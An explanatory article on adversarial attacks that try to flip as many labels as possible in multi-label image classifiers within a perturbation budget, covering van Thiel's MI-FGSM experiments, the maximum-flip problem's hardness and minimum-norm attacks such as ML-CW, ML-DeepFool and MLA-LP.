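# Adversarial attacks that flip as many labels as possible in multi-label image classifiers under a perturbation budget

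## What does it mean to flip the labels of a multi-label classifier?

A multi-label image classifier decides separately, for each label in a fixed list, whether that label applies to an image. Photo libraries use these classifiers to make pictures searchable, and the classifiers also suit medical scans because one scan can show several diseases. An adversarial attack alters an image's pixels, ideally too little for a person to notice, so that some of these decisions flip. The maximum-flip attack is designed to flip as many decisions as possible, whichever they are, without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount.

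At Delft University of Technology in about 2022, Erwin van Thiel built and tested attacks that try to flip as many labels as possible within a perturbation budget, and reported them in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*. Most of the measurements of flips under a fixed budget come from that study.

### From pixels to a set of labels

One of van Thiel's images is a photograph of a person and a fire hydrant. At a size of 448 by 448 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, it reaches the classifier as 602,112 numbers between 0 and 1. The network turns these into one raw score per label, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A sigmoid function then squeezes each logit $z$ into a confidence between 0 and 1:

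$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A label usually counts as present if its confidence is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of at least 0, and as absent otherwise. In van Thiel's illustration, three labels have logits of −1.38, 1.58 and 0.89. The sigmoid converts these to confidences of 0.20, 0.83 and 0.71, so the first label is absent and the other two are present.

For the photograph, a classifier with 80 labels gave "person" and "fire hydrant" scores of 99% each, "umbrella" 85% and "car" 76%. The other 76 labels scored below the threshold. The picture contains no umbrella or car, so two of the four predictions were wrong before any attack.

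A flip is a change in one of these yes-or-no predictions. A flip up adds a label and a flip down removes one, so this photograph has 4 possible flips down and 76 up. Flips are measured against the prediction before the attack, whether or not it was correct, so removing "umbrella" counts as a flip even though it makes the prediction more accurate. Inverting the sigmoid gives each label's logit, which shows how far the label is from flipping. "Car" at 76% has a logit of about 1.15 and "person" at 99% has one of about 4.6, and the attack has to push a logit below zero to remove its label.

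A maximum-flip attack changes only the pixels of an image, not the training data or the model, and the labels flip only in the model's output for that image. Security researchers also use "label flipping" for a different attack, a kind of data poisoning in which an attacker changes the labels attached to training images so that the model learns wrong answers.

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns single-label classifiers, which choose one class per image. They usually replace the separate sigmoids with a softmax, a function that makes all the confidences add up to 1. With the three logits above, a softmax gives 0.03, 0.64 and 0.32. If an attack raises the third logit by one, to 1.89, the softmax gives 0.02, 0.41 and 0.56. The third class now has the highest confidence, partly because raising its logit lowered the second class's confidence. Under sigmoids, the same change raises the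 third label's confidence from 0.71 to 0.87 and leaves the other two unchanged. A single-label attack can therefore succeed by pushing up one class alone. *JMA* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, calls this the best strategy for single-label classification but not, in general, for multi-label classification.

The labels are separate only from the logits onwards. The same network computes all 80 logits from the same pixels, so a perturbation that changes one logit will normally change others too.

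### The classifiers and the datasets

A typical photograph shows only a few of the things on the label list. *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 2.9 labels per image for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 possible labels, and 2.5 for VOC2007, which has 20. Absent labels therefore dominate the loss, the number that training minimizes, and the network learns too little about the labels that are present.

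Their remedy, the asymmetric loss (ASL), reduces the weight of absent labels. It subtracts a margin of 0.05 from the classifier's confidence in an absent label and ignores the label if nothing is left. Otherwise, it computes the ordinary penalty on the remainder and multiplies that penalty by the remainder's fourth power. An absent label at confidence 0.2 therefore counts about 2,700 times less than under the ordinary loss, while a present label counts in full. In van Thiel's experiments, "ASL" refers to the convolutional network TResNet trained with this loss.

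The second classifier is *Query2Label* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A backbone network turns the image into a coarse grid of features. The model also learns one vector per label, called a query. A transformer decoder compares each query with every cell of the grid and combines the features of the cells that match, and a final linear layer turns the result into that label's logit. The logit for "umbrella" can therefore depend on one corner of the image and the logit for "person" on another. The queries also exchange information with each other, so the model can learn which labels tend to occur together.

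Van Thiel chose the pair as examples of a convolutional and a transformer architecture. The two models differ less than this suggests, because his copies of Query2Label have a convolutional backbone (ResNet-101) and were trained with a simplified version of the same asymmetric loss.

The third dataset, NUS-WIDE, contains Flickr images with 81 labels, some for scenes and events instead of objects. Many of the original image links are dead, so experiments use only the images that are still available. The table shows the size of each dataset and the mean average precision (mAP) of the classifiers van Thiel attacked. mAP measures a classifier's quality as a percentage, averaging precision over many thresholds instead of relying on one.

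| Dataset | Labels | Images | mAP of ASL | mAP of Query2Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 80 | about 122,000 with labels | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | about 170,000 still available | 59.8 | 65.0 |
| VOC2007 | 20 | 9,963 | 65.0 | not attacked |

The Query2Label models are the published ones. Van Thiel trained the ASL models himself, and they score lower than the originals, for which Ben-Baruch and colleagues reported 86.6 on MS-COCO and at least 94.4 on VOC2007. The score of 65.0 for his VOC2007 model may be a copying error, because it is far below the original and matches the Query2Label score on NUS-WIDE. If the score is correct, the VOC2007 classifier was poor, and how easily its labels flip is weak evidence about good classifiers.

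### Perturbation and budget

The attack adds a perturbation $r$ to the image $x$, so that the classifier receives $x + r$. The budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest perturbation allowed, and what it permits depends on how one measures size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i| \qquad\qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

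Under an L-infinity budget, each colour value may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the permitted images fill a cube around the original. An L2 budget is shared across all the values, and the permitted images fill a ball. If every one of the 602,112 values changes by 0.031, the L2 norm of the change is about 24. Changing about 580 values from black to full brightness and leaving the rest unchanged gives the same L2 norm, but a person would be much more likely to notice it. An L-infinity budget of 0.031 rules out such large changes, and van Thiel used the L-infinity norm for his main experiments.

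Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget can be measured in grey levels, which are steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to eight levels. Van Thiel's budgets for ASL on MS-COCO run from 0.001 to 0.031, or from a quarter of a grey level to eight. The largest budget in his main experiments, for Query2Label on NUS-WIDE, is 0.234, or about sixty levels. Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds away a change of a quarter of a level, so the smallest budgets assume an attacker who can pass the numbers directly to the model.

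### How the attack finds its perturbation

Van Thiel assumed white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient of a chosen loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each colour value is changed slightly. A multi-label attack starts with a target $t$, a list with a 1 for each label the model should predict after the attack and a 0 for each label it should not. To flip every label, the attacker sets $t$ to the current prediction with every entry reversed. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's confidences are from $t$, and the attack changes the pixels to reduce $L$. $L$ is usually binary cross-entropy (BCE), which adds up one penalty per label.

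The simplest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. With a target to approach, it reads

$$x^* = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x), t)\big)$$

where $F(x)$ stands for the confidences. The sign function throws away the size of each entry in the gradient and keeps only its direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$. This fits the L-infinity budget exactly. A value whose gradient is tiny still contributes a little, moving it costs nothing extra because each value has its own allowance, and 602,112 small contributions add up. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget would lower it further.

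But the loss is only roughly linear, and over a larger distance the gradient at the starting point becomes a bad guide. Iterative FGSM therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients and named the result MI-FGSM. Nearly all of van Thiel's attacks are versions of it. With step size $\alpha$ and a running total $g$ that starts at zero, each round goes as follows:

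1. Feed the current image $x_k$ to the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. Gradients differ greatly in scale from one round to the next, and without this division a single large one could swamp the rest.
3. Multiply the running total by a decay factor $\mu$ and add the new gradient: 

$$g_{k+1} = \mu \, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(F(x_k), t)}{\|\nabla_x L(F(x_k), t)\|_1}$$

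4. Move every colour value by one step against the sign of the total: 

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

No colour value changes by more than $\alpha$ in a round, or by more than $n\alpha$ after $n$ rounds, so setting $n\alpha = \epsilon$ keeps the attack within the budget. Other iterative attacks need an extra operation to do this. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, starts from a random point near the image, so it must clip its result back into the permitted range, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out. Van Thiel's version clips only once, at the end, to keep all colour values between 0 and 1. This cannot break the budget, because the original values lie in the same range and clipping can only bring a value closer to where it started.

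Dong and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and divided the budget by it to get the step size. Van Thiel found that this worked badly for large budgets, where the steps become coarse, and instead fixed the step size at 1/2560, about a tenth of a grey level. A budget of 0.031 then takes about 79 rounds, and a budget of 0.001 takes two or three. He also set $\mu$ to 1, which makes $g$ a plain sum in which the first gradient counts as much as the latest, although his text describes it as a moving average. At $\mu = 0$, $g$ keeps only the current gradient, and the method is iterative FGSM again.

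Dong and colleagues argued that momentum steadies the direction of the steps and carries the search past poor local optima. Steadier steps also use more of the perturbation budget. A pixel value that goes up in seven rounds out of ten and down in three ends at only four tenths of its allowed change.

In their measurements, on single-label classifiers, momentum helped most against a model the attacker cannot inspect, which is not van Thiel's setting. On Inception v3, the network whose gradients they used, plain FGSM fooled the classifier on 72.3% of images, while iterative FGSM and MI-FGSM both reached 100%. When they showed the same perturbed images to another network, Inception v4, iterative FGSM fooled it on 22.8% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. Van Thiel's stated reason for choosing MI-FGSM was its built-in limit on the perturbation.

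### What an attacker might want

A single-label classifier with 80 classes can be wrong about an image in 79 ways. A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of 80 labels, so it has $2^{80}$ possible outputs, about $10^{24}$, and an attacker has to specify which of them count as success. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) formalised this with two sets of labels, one that the attack must change and one that it must leave alone. Labels in neither set may change or stay the same. In the paper's example, a spammer wants a picture to lose its "spam" label but keep "scenery", so that a recommendation system sends it to people who like landscapes.

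Several standard goals have developed from this scheme. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier ones and adds the goal of showing many labels. The table applies the main goals to the photograph of the person and the hydrant, for which the classifier predicts four of 80 labels.

| Goal | Labels to change | Flips in the photograph |
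|---|---|---|
| Hide one label | one predicted label | 1 down |
| Add one label | one absent label | 1 up |
| Swap | one predicted and one absent label | 1 down, 1 up |
| Hide all | every predicted label | 4 down |
| Show many | as many absent labels as possible | up to 76 up |
| Invert all | every label | 4 down, 76 up |
| Flip as many as possible | any labels | as many of the 80 as the budget allows |

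Hiding true labels is the natural goal when missing a label causes the harm. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that aims to make a classifier wrong about every disease the patient really has. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) observe that a narrower attack, on chosen labels, often changes others by accident. They also observe that adding a penalty for these changes produces gradients that strongly oppose the attack. In a maximum-flip attack, accidental flips count toward the goal.

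Inverting all labels and flipping as many as possible can have the same result if the perturbation budget is large enough. They differ when the budget is too small to flip all 80 labels, which is the case the maximum-flip attack is designed for. An attack that must invert every label fails in that case whether it flips 5 or 75, and its objective does not favor flipping 75.

The maximum number of flipped labels also measures worst-case damage. No attack, whatever its goal, can flip more labels in an image than the true maximum for a given budget. Van Thiel makes the more practical argument that a maximum-flip attack could make a classifier useless, and that developers have to find the greatest weaknesses before they can repair them.

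The maximum number of flips counts all changed decisions equally, but in a car's camera, losing the "person" label could matter more than gaining thirty false furniture labels. MI-FGSM finds a perturbation within the budget, but not necessarily the one that flips the most labels, so the number it flips is a lower bound on the maximum. A low count can mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor.

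## What is the maximum-flip problem, and why is it hard?

For a classifier with $m$ labels, confidences $F_1, \dots, F_m$ and threshold $\tau$, van Thiel writes the maximum-flip problem as

$$\max_r \ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[F_j(x+r) \ge \tau\big] \oplus \big[F_j(x) \ge \tau\big] \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Each square bracket is true if label $j$ counts as present and false otherwise. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of the two brackets is true. A label therefore adds 1 to the sum if its prediction differs between $x$ and $x + r$, and 0 otherwise.

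A gradient attack cannot maximize this sum directly. The sum changes only when a label's score crosses its threshold, and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so the gradient does not indicate how to change the pixels. The attacker has to replace the sum with a smooth loss such as BCE. That loss needs a target $t$, which is not part of the original problem, so the attacker also has to choose which labels to try to flip.

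### Counting against the prediction or against the truth

Van Thiel describes his study as the first, to his knowledge, on maximum-flip attacks that keep to a perturbation budget. The quantity itself is older. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, defined it as a measure of how vulnerable a classifier is. For an image whose true labels $y_j$ are $+1$ (present) or $-1$ (absent), and a classifier with scores $z_j$, their definition amounts to

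$$C^*(x) = \max_{T:\ \|r_T\| \le \epsilon} \ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big(y_j \ne \text{sgn}(z_j(x + r_T))\big)$$

$T$ is a set of labels, and $r_T$ is the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on every label in $T$ and right on all the others. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The definition takes the smallest perturbation for each possible set, then the largest set whose perturbation fits the budget. Searching directly over perturbations within the budget would give the same number, because any such perturbation makes some set of labels wrong, and the smallest perturbation for that set is no larger.

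A year later, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) averaged this maximum over the distribution of images and called the result the classifier's attackability. Both papers measure the budget in the L2 norm, while van Thiel uses L-infinity.

The more important difference is what counts as a flip. Van Thiel counts the labels whose predictions the attack changed, while Yang and colleagues count the labels whose predictions are wrong after the attack. The classifier wrongly predicted an umbrella and a car in the photograph of the person and the hydrant. Suppose it was right about the other 78 labels. Before any attack, van Thiel's count is 0 and Yang and colleagues' count is 2. If an attack removes "umbrella", van Thiel's count rises to 1 and Yang and colleagues' count falls to 1. If an attack inverts all 80 predictions,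 the counts are 80 and 78.

For any image, the two maxima differ by at most the number of labels the classifier got wrong before the attack, because the two counts disagree only on those labels. The distinction matters little when the classifier is accurate. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues eliminated the difference by using only images on which the classifier had every label right. One practical advantage of Van Thiel's count is that an attacker can compute it without knowing the true labels.

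### Boundaries inside a box

Each label splits the space of possible images into a region where the classifier predicts the label and a region where it does not. The decision boundary between them consists of the images whose logit for that label is exactly 0. Van Thiel describes the attack as a journey that starts at $x$ and must cross as many boundaries as possible, with a limit on the distance travelled in each dimension. For the photograph, these limits form a 602,112-dimensional box, and each of the 80 boundaries either passes through the box or lies outside it.

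Suppose a label's logit is a linear function of the pixels, $z(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per colour value. A perturbation $r$ changes the logit by $w \cdot r$. Under an L-infinity budget, colour value $i$ can contribute at most $|w_i|\,\epsilon$ to this change, and it does so when it moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the right direction. All the values together can shift the logit by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of $w$. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is therefore

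$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|z(x)|}{\|w\|_1}$$

This is the L-infinity distance from the image to the boundary. For an L2 budget, the L2 norm of the weights replaces the L1 norm.

The formula shows why small budgets can have such a large effect. "Person" has a logit of about 4.6 in the photograph, so removing it with a budget of 0.031 requires absolute weights that add up to about 148. Across 602,112 colour values, that is an average weight of 0.00025, so changing a single value from black to full brightness would typically barely move the logit.

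Close to the starting image, one can use the gradient of a neural network's logit in place of $w$, even though the logit is not linear. Yang and colleagues use this first-order approximation to estimate how far an attack has to go in a given direction. The approximation gets worse with distance because the real boundaries can curve.

Van Thiel also reasons with straight boundaries, but he justifies them by treating the confidence as roughly linear in the pixels. That cannot hold over long distances, because a confidence must stay between 0 and 1. The logit is a better candidate for a linear approximation, and the boundary is the same whether it is defined by the confidence or the logit. He uses straight boundaries only to explain the problem, and MI-FGSM does not require them.

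### An example with two pixels

Two pixels and two labels are enough to show how a budget can go to waste. Let the image start at $x = (0, 0)$, with pixel values measured from the starting image so that they can be negative. The logits are

$$z_a = x_1 + x_2 - 1 \qquad\qquad z_b = x_1 - x_2 - 1$$

Both logits start at −1, so both labels are absent with a confidence of 0.27. The absolute weights add up to 2 for each label, so each boundary is at a distance of 1/2 = 0.5. The attacker can add label $a$ alone by moving to (0.5, 0.5), or label $b$ alone by moving to (0.5, −0.5).

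Adding both labels requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$. Summing these conditions gives $2x_1 \ge 2$, so $x_1$ must rise by at least 1. The smallest change that adds both labels is a move to (1, 0), which takes twice the budget of adding either label alone.

With a budget of 0.6, an attack on both labels adds their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), to get (2, 0). The gradients cancel at the second pixel, so the attack raises only the first pixel and ends at (0.6, 0). Both logits are then −0.4 and both confidences have risen to 0.40, but neither label has flipped. An attack on label $a$ alone would have reached (0.6, 0.6), where $z_a$ is 0.2, and flipped one label. With a budget of 1, the attack on both labels reaches (1, 0) and flips both, while the attack on $a$ alone still flips only one.

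Van Thiel draws the same situation in a diagram with two boundaries. He also simulated a two-pixel image with five boundaries. An attack that steered toward all five at once crossed none within the smaller of two boxes and all five within the larger one.

The cost of a second label depends on how its boundary lies relative to the first. Each label in the table is as easy to flip on its own as label $a$:

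| Logit of the second label | Budget for this label alone | Budget for this label and $a$ together |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 - 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ (label $b$) | 0.5 | 1 |
| $-x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | 0.5 | impossible |

The label in the first row needs no extra perturbation, because the move to (0.5, 0.5) that adds $a$ also adds this label. No budget is large enough to add both $a$ and the label in the last row, because their logits always sum to −2 and so cannot both reach 0.

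Yang and colleagues make a similar point with two drawings. A perturbation of a given size flips only one label when the two labels' boundaries are at right angles, but flips both when the boundaries are nearly parallel. They attribute nearly parallel boundaries to correlation between labels, because a classifier that has learned that two labels tend to occur together is likely to give them similar boundaries.

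### Why the search is combinatorial

For linear logits, the difficulty lies in finding the largest set of labels that can flip together. Once a set is chosen, each flip is one linear inequality, and standard algorithms can quickly find a point inside the box that satisfies all of them or establish that none exists.

Flipping the label with the nearest boundary first does not always flip the most labels. We can keep label $a$ and the label with logit $2x_1 - 1$, both at a distance of 0.5, and add a third with logit $-x_1 - x_2 - 0.9$, at a distance of 0.45. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker who starts with the nearest label flips the third one and then cannot flip either of the others. The best attack flips the other two instead.

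To be certain of the maximum, an attacker may have to check a great many sets of labels. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose 10 labels out of 80, and testing them all at a thousand sets per second would take about 52 years. If two labels cannot flip together within the budget, the attacker can discard every larger set that contains both. Branch-and-bound algorithms use such eliminations, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

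The difficulty also depends on the number of pixels. In a two-pixel image, 80 straight boundaries cut the plane into at most 3,241 regions, and an attacker could check them all. In a space of 602,112 dimensions, 80 such boundaries produce all $2^{80}$ combinations of labels if none of the 80 weight vectors is a weighted sum of the others. An attacker without limits could then flip any set of labels, so flipping one label can rule out flipping another only because the perturbation must stay within a small box.

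Yang and colleagues state that computing their maximum is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yang and colleagues base their claim on the problem's form, a mixed-integer non-linear program, which combines yes-or-no choices (whether a label is in the set) with continuous ones (how far each pixel moves). This form alone does not prove that the problem is NP-hard, because easy problems can be written that way too.

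For linear logits there is firmer ground in an older problem from optimisation. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, describe it as follows: given a list of linear inequalities that cannot all hold at once, find a solution that satisfies as many as possible. The problem is NP-hard. Amaldi, Bruglieri and Casale, in *A Two-Phase Relaxation-Based Heuristic for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, treat the version in which every variable must also stay between fixed bounds, and they describe this version as NP-hard as well. The bounds play the role of the box. In their formulation, with the symbols changed to fit the attack, the problem is

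$$\max \ \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \qquad \text{subject to} \quad s_j\,(z_j(x) + w_j \cdot r) + M(1 - u_j) \ge 0, \quad -\epsilon \le r_i \le \epsilon, \quad u_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

The switch $u_j$ is 1 if the attack has to flip label $j$. The sign $s_j$ is $+1$ for a label that starts absent and $-1$ for one that starts present, so the first term is non-negative once the logit reaches or crosses 0. The constant $M$ is large enough that the constraint holds regardless of the logit when $u_j = 0$.

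This translation turns every linear maximum-flip problem into a feasible-subsystem problem, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy. The maximum-flip problem is a special case in which the starting image violates every inequality, since no label has flipped yet.

This restriction does not help, because any feasible-subsystem problem with $m$ inequalities $a_j \cdot x \ge b_j$ and variables between −1 and 1 can be turned into a linear maximum-flip problem. The classifier has one pixel per variable and one extra pixel $p$. It has one label per inequality, with logit $a_j \cdot x - (b_j - \delta)\,p - \delta$ for some small positive $\delta$, and $m + 1$ further labels with logit $p - 1$. Every logit is negative at the all-zero image. With a budget of 1, the best attack has to set $p = 1$, because this flips $m + 1$ labels and only $m$ others exist. The remaining logits then become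 $a_j \cdot x - b_j$, and flipping as many of them as possible is exactly the original problem. A fast algorithm for every linear maximum-flip problem would therefore also solve the bounded feasible-subsystem problem quickly.

Accepting an approximate answer helps only in part. Amaldi and colleagues report that a fast algorithm can always satisfy at least half as many inequalities as the best solution, but that no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the best unless every problem in the class NP has a fast algorithm. When the variables have no bounds, a random direction shows why one half is achievable. Nearly always, each inequality holds far enough out either in that direction or in the opposite one, so one of the two satisfies at least half of them. This argument fails for an attacker whose budget prevents going far enough out. Yang and colleagues propose a greedy search called GASE,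 which has its own approximation guarantee.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of labels and pixels grows, so the problem may still be easy for a particular photograph and classifier. For a real network, the linear version of the problem is only an approximation, so the perturbation that solves it may flip fewer labels than predicted.

### The true maximum and what an attack finds

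Let $N(\epsilon)$ be the true maximum number of flips in an image at budget $\epsilon$. This number cannot fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. In the example with labels $a$ and $b$, $N$ is 0 for budgets below 0.5, 1 for budgets from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and 2 for budgets of 1 or more. The average of $N$ over a fixed set of images cannot fall either.

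An attack can find fewer flips when its budget grows. When van Thiel attacked the ASL classifier on NUS-WIDE with BCE, the average over 100 random images fell from 69.2 flips at a budget of 0.086 to 68.6 at 0.115 and 65.0 at 0.144. If he drew new images for each budget, chance could account for some of the drop, but the total difference of 4.2 flips is about 2.4 times its standard error, so the attack probably did worse with more budget.

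His version of MI-FGSM uses a fixed step size and no random start. On the same image, the attack with a budget of 0.144 therefore repeats the roughly 220 rounds of the attack with a budget of 0.086, reaching the better result, and then moves past it during about 150 more rounds. One possible cause of the drop is the clipping at the end. Colour values can leave the range from 0 to 1 during the attack, and more of them do so when the budget is large. Forcing them back may undo some flips. The attack could avoid the drop by clipping a copy of the image after each round, counting its flips and keeping the best copy.

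Each attack gives only a lower bound on $N$. Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image gives a better one. Similarly, to estimate how many labels a budget can flip, Van Thiel runs the attack with two different losses and uses the higher count, which he calls a "lower bound estimate".

An upper bound on $N$ requires a proof that no perturbation in the box flips more labels. When the logits are linear, one can compute the distance to each label's boundary and count the labels within the budget, because no perturbation in the box can flip the others. In the two-pixel example at a budget of 0.6, both labels are within reach, so $N$ is at most 2. The attack on label $a$ shows that $N$ is at least 1, and the true value is 1. Counting the labels that can be attacked individually does not give a valid upper bound for a real network, because an attack on a single label may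 fail even when a perturbation that flips it exists.

Lower bounds are enough to compare two attacks on the same classifier and images, since the attack that flips more labels comes closer to the maximum. They are weaker evidence about which of two classifiers is more robust, because the same attack may come closer to the maximum on one than on the other.

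## Why do attacks without a fixed budget leave visible marks?

A maximum-flip attack tries to flip as many labels as possible with a perturbation of fixed size. In many earlier attacks on multi-label classifiers, the attacker instead chooses which labels to flip, and the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that flips them. These minimum-norm attacks don't let the attacker set a budget, so the attacker learns the size of the perturbation only after the attack finishes.

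An attack without a fixed budget must target every label to flip as many as possible. Van Thiel did this with three minimum-norm attacks on the photograph of the person and the fire hydrant. ML-CW flipped 78 of the 80 labels but left visible artefacts. ML-DeepFool flipped only 8, and its perturbation is also visible. MLA-LP flipped 12 with a smaller perturbation.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

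All three attacks start from the same problem. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if label $j$ has to end up present and $-1$ if it has to end up absent. The attack should then solve

$$\min_r \ \|r\| \qquad \text{subject to} \quad s_j\big(F_j(x+r) - \tau\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every target label } j$$

To invert the whole prediction, an attacker must find a perturbation that satisfies all 80 of these constraints.

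Song and colleagues built ML-CW from a single-label attack by Carlini and Wagner. It replaces the constraints with penalties and minimises a single sum by gradient descent:

$$\min_r \ \|r\| + \lambda \sum_j \max\big(0,\ -s_j(F_j(x+r) - \tau)\big)$$

Each term in the sum is a hinge penalty, which measures how far a confidence is on the wrong side of its threshold. If the attack has to remove "person" at 99%, that label contributes 0.49. The penalty falls to zero once the confidence reaches 50%, and pushing the label further doesn't reduce it any more. In van Thiel's photograph, ML-CW left "car" at 47% and "person" at 41%.

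The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily a missed label is penalized relative to a larger perturbation, and the attack finds it by trial. Song and colleagues started at 100,000 and tried ten values, with up to 1,000 gradient steps for each. The attack multiplies $\lambda$ by ten after a failure and halves it after a success. It keeps the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints across these runs, and compares sizes only to break a tie. It would therefore keep a perturbation that flips 77 labels with changes of 80 grey levels over one that flips 76 with changes of 20.

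The perturbation's size has little influence within a run either. If $\lambda$ is 100,000 and one label is still 0.01 short of its threshold, the penalty adds 1,000 to the sum. Turning an entirely black image of 448 by 448 pixels white would add only 776, the L2 norm of that change. Only the size term matters once every label has flipped, because all the penalties are then zero and gradient descent can shrink the perturbation until some label is about to flip back. If even one label never flips, the attack never reaches this stage, and it multiplies $\lambda$ by ten after each failed run.

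ML-DeepFool, also by Song and colleagues, adapts a single-label attack called DeepFool. It assumes that a small perturbation changes each confidence linearly:

$$F(x+r) \approx F(x) + J r$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, has one row per label, and each row is the gradient of that label's confidence. Let $d_j = \tau - F_j(x)$ be the change that takes label $j$ to its threshold. There are far more colour values than labels, so many perturbations satisfy $Jr = d$. The one with the smallest L2 norm is

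$$r = J^T (J J^T)^{-1} d$$

The matrix in front of $d$ is the pseudo-inverse of $J$. ML-DeepFool applies this formula, recomputes the gradients at the new image and repeats. Song and colleagues ran it for at most twenty rounds in their experiments. They warn that it may not converge, so ML-DeepFool keeps the best perturbation, chosen by the same rule as in ML-CW.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, introduced the third attack, MLA-LP. It also relies on a linear approximation, but it minimises the L-infinity norm and approximates a loss for each label instead of the confidence. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, with the notation changed to match, the problem is

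$$\min_{r,\,u} \ u \qquad \text{subject to} \quad -u \le r_i \le u, \qquad \nabla_x L_j(x) \cdot r \ \le\ L_j(\tau) - L_j(F_j(x))$$

Here $u$ is the largest change to any colour value. The last condition requires each label's predicted loss to fall to or below its value at the threshold. The problem is linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the smallest $u$.

The choice of norm affects how the perturbation looks. Suppose two pixels have weights of 3 and 1 in a label's score, and the score has to rise by 4. The smallest change in the L2 norm is (1.2, 0.4), which puts most of the change on the more influential pixel. The smallest change in the L-infinity norm is (1, 1). For an image with 602,112 colour values and 80 labels, an optimal L-infinity solution at a corner of the feasible region changes at least 602,033 of the values by exactly $u$. The pseudo-inverse concentrates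 the change where the gradients are large.

### What it costs to satisfy every label

The L2 length of ML-DeepFool's step is $\sqrt{d^T (JJ^T)^{-1} d}$, which depends on how the labels' gradients lie relative to each other. Take two labels whose gradients both have length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The squared length of the step is then

$$\|r\|_2^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2c\,d_1 d_2}{1 - c^2}$$

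If $c$ is 0.99, the gradients are nearly parallel, and a perturbation that raises one score raises the other by almost as much. Raising both scores by 1 takes a step of length 1.0, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes a step of length 14.1, because opposite changes can only come from the small difference between the two gradients.

This can happen in a real image when a classifier has learned that two labels tend to occur together but predicts only one of them. Inverting the prediction then means removing that label and adding the other. If the classifier predicts neither, the attack has to raise both scores, and raising the second takes almost no extra perturbation. In the photograph, 4 labels have to go down while 76 go up, so the hard pairs are those that combine one of the 4 with a closely related absent label. Mahmood and Elhamifar found a related problem, in which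 gradients oppose each other when an attack has to keep other labels fixed. An attack on all labels keeps none fixed, but it still has to move the scores of some related labels in opposite directions.

The attack only needs each score to reach or pass its threshold, but the pseudo-inverse moves each score exactly to its threshold, which can make the step longer than necessary. The table gives the length of the pseudo-inverse step and of the shortest sufficient step for the same two gradients with a cosine of 0.99.

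| Changes needed in the two scores | Length if both must be exact | Length if each may go further |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +1 and +0.5 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| +1 and −1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the middle row, a step of length 1 along the first gradient raises the first score by 1 and the second by 0.99, which is more than enough. The pseudo-inverse step raises the second score by only 0.5 but is more than three times as long.

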